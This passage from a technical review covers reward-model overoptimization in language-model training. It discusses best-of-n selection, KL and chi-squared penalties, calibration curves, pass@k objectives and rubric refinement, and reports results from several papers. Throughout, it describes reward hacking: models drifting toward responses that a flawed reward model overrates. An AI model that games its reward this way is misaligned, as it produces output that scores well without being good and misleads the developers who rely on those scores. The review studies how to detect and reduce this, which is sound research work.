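The experiments are better evidence. Hsu and colleagues used three sets of maths and science questions, three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, four reward models, and up to 1,024 samples per question. With best-of-n and exponential weights, accuracy often rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. A cautious alternative based on Huang and colleagues' method avoided the fall but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails beat all the alternatives in some pairings, such as Mistral 7B with a 2-billion-parameter reward model on competition maths, but only matched best-of-n or the cautious method in others. Results were similar on open-ended requests, where another reward model's scores were used as the measure of true quality.

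Weights of 1 + r/λ stop helping because they limit the selected response's average score. If the base policy's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average can't exceed two thirds, however many samples the developer draws and however small λ is, while best-of-n's average would approach 1 with more samples. The exact optimum under a chi-squared penalty favors high scores more strongly because it subtracts a constant from every score before weighting. With λ = 0.1 and the penalty as Hsu and colleagues define it in their proof, that optimum reaches an average score of 0.85, against 0.64 for the simpler weights. They define the cautious method by the simpler weights, which may partly explain why it stops improving early.

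The larger weakness is that κ describes only how the scores are spread. Two prompts with the same spread get the same α, even if the reward model is accurate on only one of them. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and can mislead when the scores form several clusters. A developer who wants to give rare high scores their full weight still needs graded examples showing that those scores are accurate.

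If the goal is to win comparisons, it can be enough for a reward model to order most pairs of base-policy responses correctly. Under that assumption alone, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, and that the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than an alternative they propose. Their alternative penalizes a policy only for making responses more than M times as likely as under the base policy. If the penalty is large enough, this produces a quantilizer that samples from the top 1/M of responses.

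The result doesn't support unlimited optimization, since a very large n can still lower the win rate. Sriraman and Block also show that ordering most pairs correctly doesn't guarantee high average quality.

### When only the best of several outputs counts

A programmer may ask a model for four solutions and keep whichever passes the tests. The developer then wants the best of the four to be as good as possible, and a mediocre solution adds little even if it is reliable.

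*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) studies training a model to maximize the expected best score among K responses. It uses the fact that a response with score s adds max(0, s − M) to the best score, where M is the best score among the other K − 1. Averaged over M, this gain is a convex function of s whose slope is the chance that s exceeds M. With K = 4, an extra point counts for 0.125 at the median of the model's responses, 0.73 at the 90th percentile and 0.97, nearly its full weight, at the 99th.

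The convex curve that Balashankar and colleagues recommend for best-of-4 win rates has a similar shape. At the start of training, the ideal curve's slope at percentile q is 16q⁶, or 0.25 at the median and 8.5 at the 90th percentile. In their calculations, exp(10q) was almost as good as the exact curve. Win rates improved more on summarization (up to 8%) than on helpfulness (up to 3%).

A right-or-wrong reward takes only two values, so the score can't be curved, but the objective still changes how much each question matters. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, at least one of k samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This probability is concave in p, even though the same objective is convex in a single response's score. With k = 8, the slope in p is 3.8 at p = 10% and 0.06 at p = 50%, so training concentrates on hard questions.

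In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained two language models this way on competition maths problems. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Model | Trained for | One sample | Best of 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | k = 1 | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | k = 8 | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | k = 1 | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | k = 8 | 48.6% | 61.9% |

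Training for eight samples raised the share of problems solved with 16 samples by about 5 or 6 percentage points, and lowered the share solved with one sample by 2 or 3. Walder and Karkhanis also show, in a toy problem where the reward rises up to a cliff and then drops to zero, that the best policy moves closer to the cliff as k, the number of samples, grows. More samples go over the edge, but at least one is more likely to land just short of it.

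This case for convexity depends on how accurately the best output is chosen. A unit test can discard a bad program, but a flawed reward model may select it. Suppose a reward model ranks a certain kind of bad response above everything else, and the language model writes such a response 10% of the time. Best-of-4 with that reward model returns one 34% of the time, whereas with an accurate checker it would return a bad response only when all four were bad. A convex curve would raise the 34% further by training the language model to write such responses more often.

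Keeping several outputs doesn't remove this problem either. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) studies the case where k answers are submitted from a larger pool and only one has to be correct. Choosing them by reward score doesn't reliably improve results as the pool grows. The paper's method relies on reward scores only for answers to which the base policy gives enough probability, since the reward model's training data included few examples of the rest.

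### Errors at the low end

A concave curve is steepest at low scores, so it helps least when the reward model's worst errors are at low scores. Lowering β to compensate for the curve's flatness at high scores makes this worse. In the example with three kinds of response, matching the raw score's KL divergence required a β of about 0.15. Each point of score far below the reference then multiplies the odds of a response by about 800, compared with 2.7 for the raw score with β = 1. If the reward model gives a low score to a correct proof because of its unusual notation, the trained model will practically never write it.

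Rare, very low scores also dominate an average log-sigmoid. If the reward model wrongly scores one response 50 points below the reference, offsetting that mistake requires raising about 70 other responses from the reference level to far above it.

A floor on the score and the plain sigmoid both limit this damage, but they give little or no reward for improving very poor responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues instead favour curves that double the weight of low harmlessness scores, so these curves need a reward model that scores bad responses accurately.

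### Quality that falls at the top

If quality falls at the highest scores, a curve that only flattens corrects too little. The developer needs either a measured curve that turns down at those scores or weaker optimization, such as a smaller n in best-of-n.

Another option is to correct individual responses. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small model on typical responses, then lower a new response's reward according to the model's prediction error on it, which they treat as a sign that the response is unusual. If a familiar answer scores 5 and a strange one scores 7 but loses 3 for strangeness, best-of-n returns the familiar answer. A function of the score alone couldn't distinguish a strange answer that scores 7 from a familiar one with the same score.

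Yu and colleagues report that this method substantially reduces reward hacking in best-of-n, and they regard some earlier methods as too conservative to benefit from extra samples. The method could also penalize an exceptionally good response, because such a response may be unusual too. Where rare excellent responses matter most, the developer has to check that the deductions fall mainly on bad responses.

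### Slower learning

Flattening the score also shrinks the differences that reinforcement learning uses to improve a model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives a lower bound on the training time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward among the starting model's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the bound tenfold.

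The log-sigmoid's effect is small at first and grows as the responses improve. If most scores are close to one point below the reference, the slope is 0.73, so the curve roughly halves the variance and raises the bound by a factor of 1.2. If most are close to three points above it, the slope is 0.05 and the bound rises nearly eightfold.

An experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of shrinking score differences. The researchers treated a strong reward model's scores as true quality. They made a copy that ranked every response in the same order but with smaller gaps between scores, as a rising, flattening curve would. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which correctly ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the starting model's responses. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with each reward model, true quality rose much more slowly with the perfectly ordered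 copy than with less accurate reward models.

The size of the rewards doesn't explain this, because the researchers normalized all the reward models to a common scale. The copy's variance on the starting model's responses was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary reward models. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality correlated more strongly with a combination of variance and accuracy (0.94) than with variance alone (0.83), though the comparison covers only a few reward models.

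A developer can undo part of the slowdown by multiplying all the rewards by a constant or dividing them by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. Gains at the top will still count for less than equal gains lower down, which is the purpose of the curve. If the gains at the top are illusory, learning them slowly is an advantage. The paper's longer runs support this, since true quality levelled off sooner with the ordinary reward models and could then fall. Slow learning is a real drawback only where the high scores are accurate and the extra quality is worth having.

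### Measuring the best responses more accurately

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw a different lesson from overoptimization, arguing that errors among the best responses do the most harm, so developers should learn to tell excellent responses from merely great ones. Two of the researchers, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch, also worked on the paper that proposed the log-sigmoid.

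Their theorem assumes that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among the base policy's responses, and that the reward model gives out the same set of scores but may assign them to the wrong responses. Write g(s) for the true quality of a response that scores s. At the KL-penalized optimum,

average quality = ∫₀¹ g(s) · e^(s/β) ds / ∫₀¹ e^(s/β) ds

The KL divergence depends only on β, so the mistakes change quality without changing the divergence. Because e^(s/β) grows fast, mistakes at high scores affect quality far more than those at low scores. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by reversing the ranking in part of the range. The table applies their formula to several such cases.

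| Ranking by the reward model | Average quality with β = 0.1 (KL of 1.3) | Average quality with β = 0.01 (KL of 3.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Top 10% reversed | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Top half reversed | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Bottom half reversed | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Bottom 90% reversed | 0.64 | 0.99 |

Under strong optimization, a reward model that ranks only the top tenth of responses correctly does as well as a perfect one. If a model's only errors are in that top tenth, it looks fine at first but falls behind as optimization gets stronger.

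The theorem covers only ranking mistakes. A reward model that ranks every response correctly but exaggerates the gaps at the top would break the assumption that the set of scores stays the same. The theorem therefore can't show whether a rising calibration curve should bend. It also leaves out random noise, since it assumes that every response of a given quality gets the same score.

Zhang and colleagues use rubrics, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria, to improve accuracy at the top. One language model writes a rubric for each prompt, another checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. They then show the first model two strong responses and ask it to add criteria that separate them. In one medical case, two excellent answers tied until the model added a criterion requiring the answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

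They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on these rewards and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. "Good" pairs came from a weaker Gemini model and "great" pairs from a stronger one, while the last row uses a wider range of strong models. The two accuracy columns show how often the rubrics agreed with the judge on pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B and from the weaker base model.

| Rubrics | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy, stronger responses | Accuracy, weaker responses |
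|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four diverse great pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Compared with one good pair, one great pair made the rubrics more accurate on stronger responses and less accurate on weaker ones, and the trained model won more often in all three areas. The other rows are harder to interpret because accuracy improved on both kinds of response. Accuracies below 50% don't mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing, since ties counted as errors. These scorers, at least, were more reliable at the low end.

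GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so the gains partly measure agreement with that model. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to separate overoptimization from differences in preference between the rubric writer and the judge. Scores also rose on two professional benchmarks with expert-written rubrics, from 0.300 to 0.351 in health and from 0.269 to 0.302 in finance. In longer training runs, win rates with the initial rubrics peaked early and fell quickly, while those with the refined, diverse rubrics held up until late in training.

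### Whether to discount or to measure

A developer can discount high scores to make better use of an existing reward model, and can also refine the rubrics to produce a better one. If the reward model ranks the top tenth in reverse order, very strong optimization on the raw score leads to a quality of 0.90. Capping the score at the 90th percentile makes the model choose evenly among the top tenth, which raises average quality to 0.95 and recovers half of the loss without new data. Refining the rubrics so that the reward model ranks the top tenth correctly would recover the rest, bringing quality to 1.

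If a developer improves the measurements but keeps the old curve, the curve can cancel most of the improvement. Suppose new data let a reward model distinguish reliably between a great response, 3 points above the reference, and an excellent one, 4 points above it. The log-sigmoid with β = 1 would multiply the odds of the excellent response over the great one by only 1.03, so the new information would hardly affect training. The developer should raise the reference or measure the calibration curve again.

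A response that meets every criterion in a rubric gets the maximum reward of 1, so Zhang and colleagues are also training toward a standard of "good enough". Adding criteria raises that standard.

The two papers disagree mainly about how much differences among the best responses matter. The log-sigmoid paper treats them as hardly noticeable, while *Chasing the Tail* treats them as the most important. Either can be right, depending on the task.

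Better measurement also isn't always available. The refined rubrics relied on responses from models much stronger than the one in training, and a developer training the strongest existing model has no such source. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning or rewriting could supply better examples, but someone still has to recognise which ones are better.
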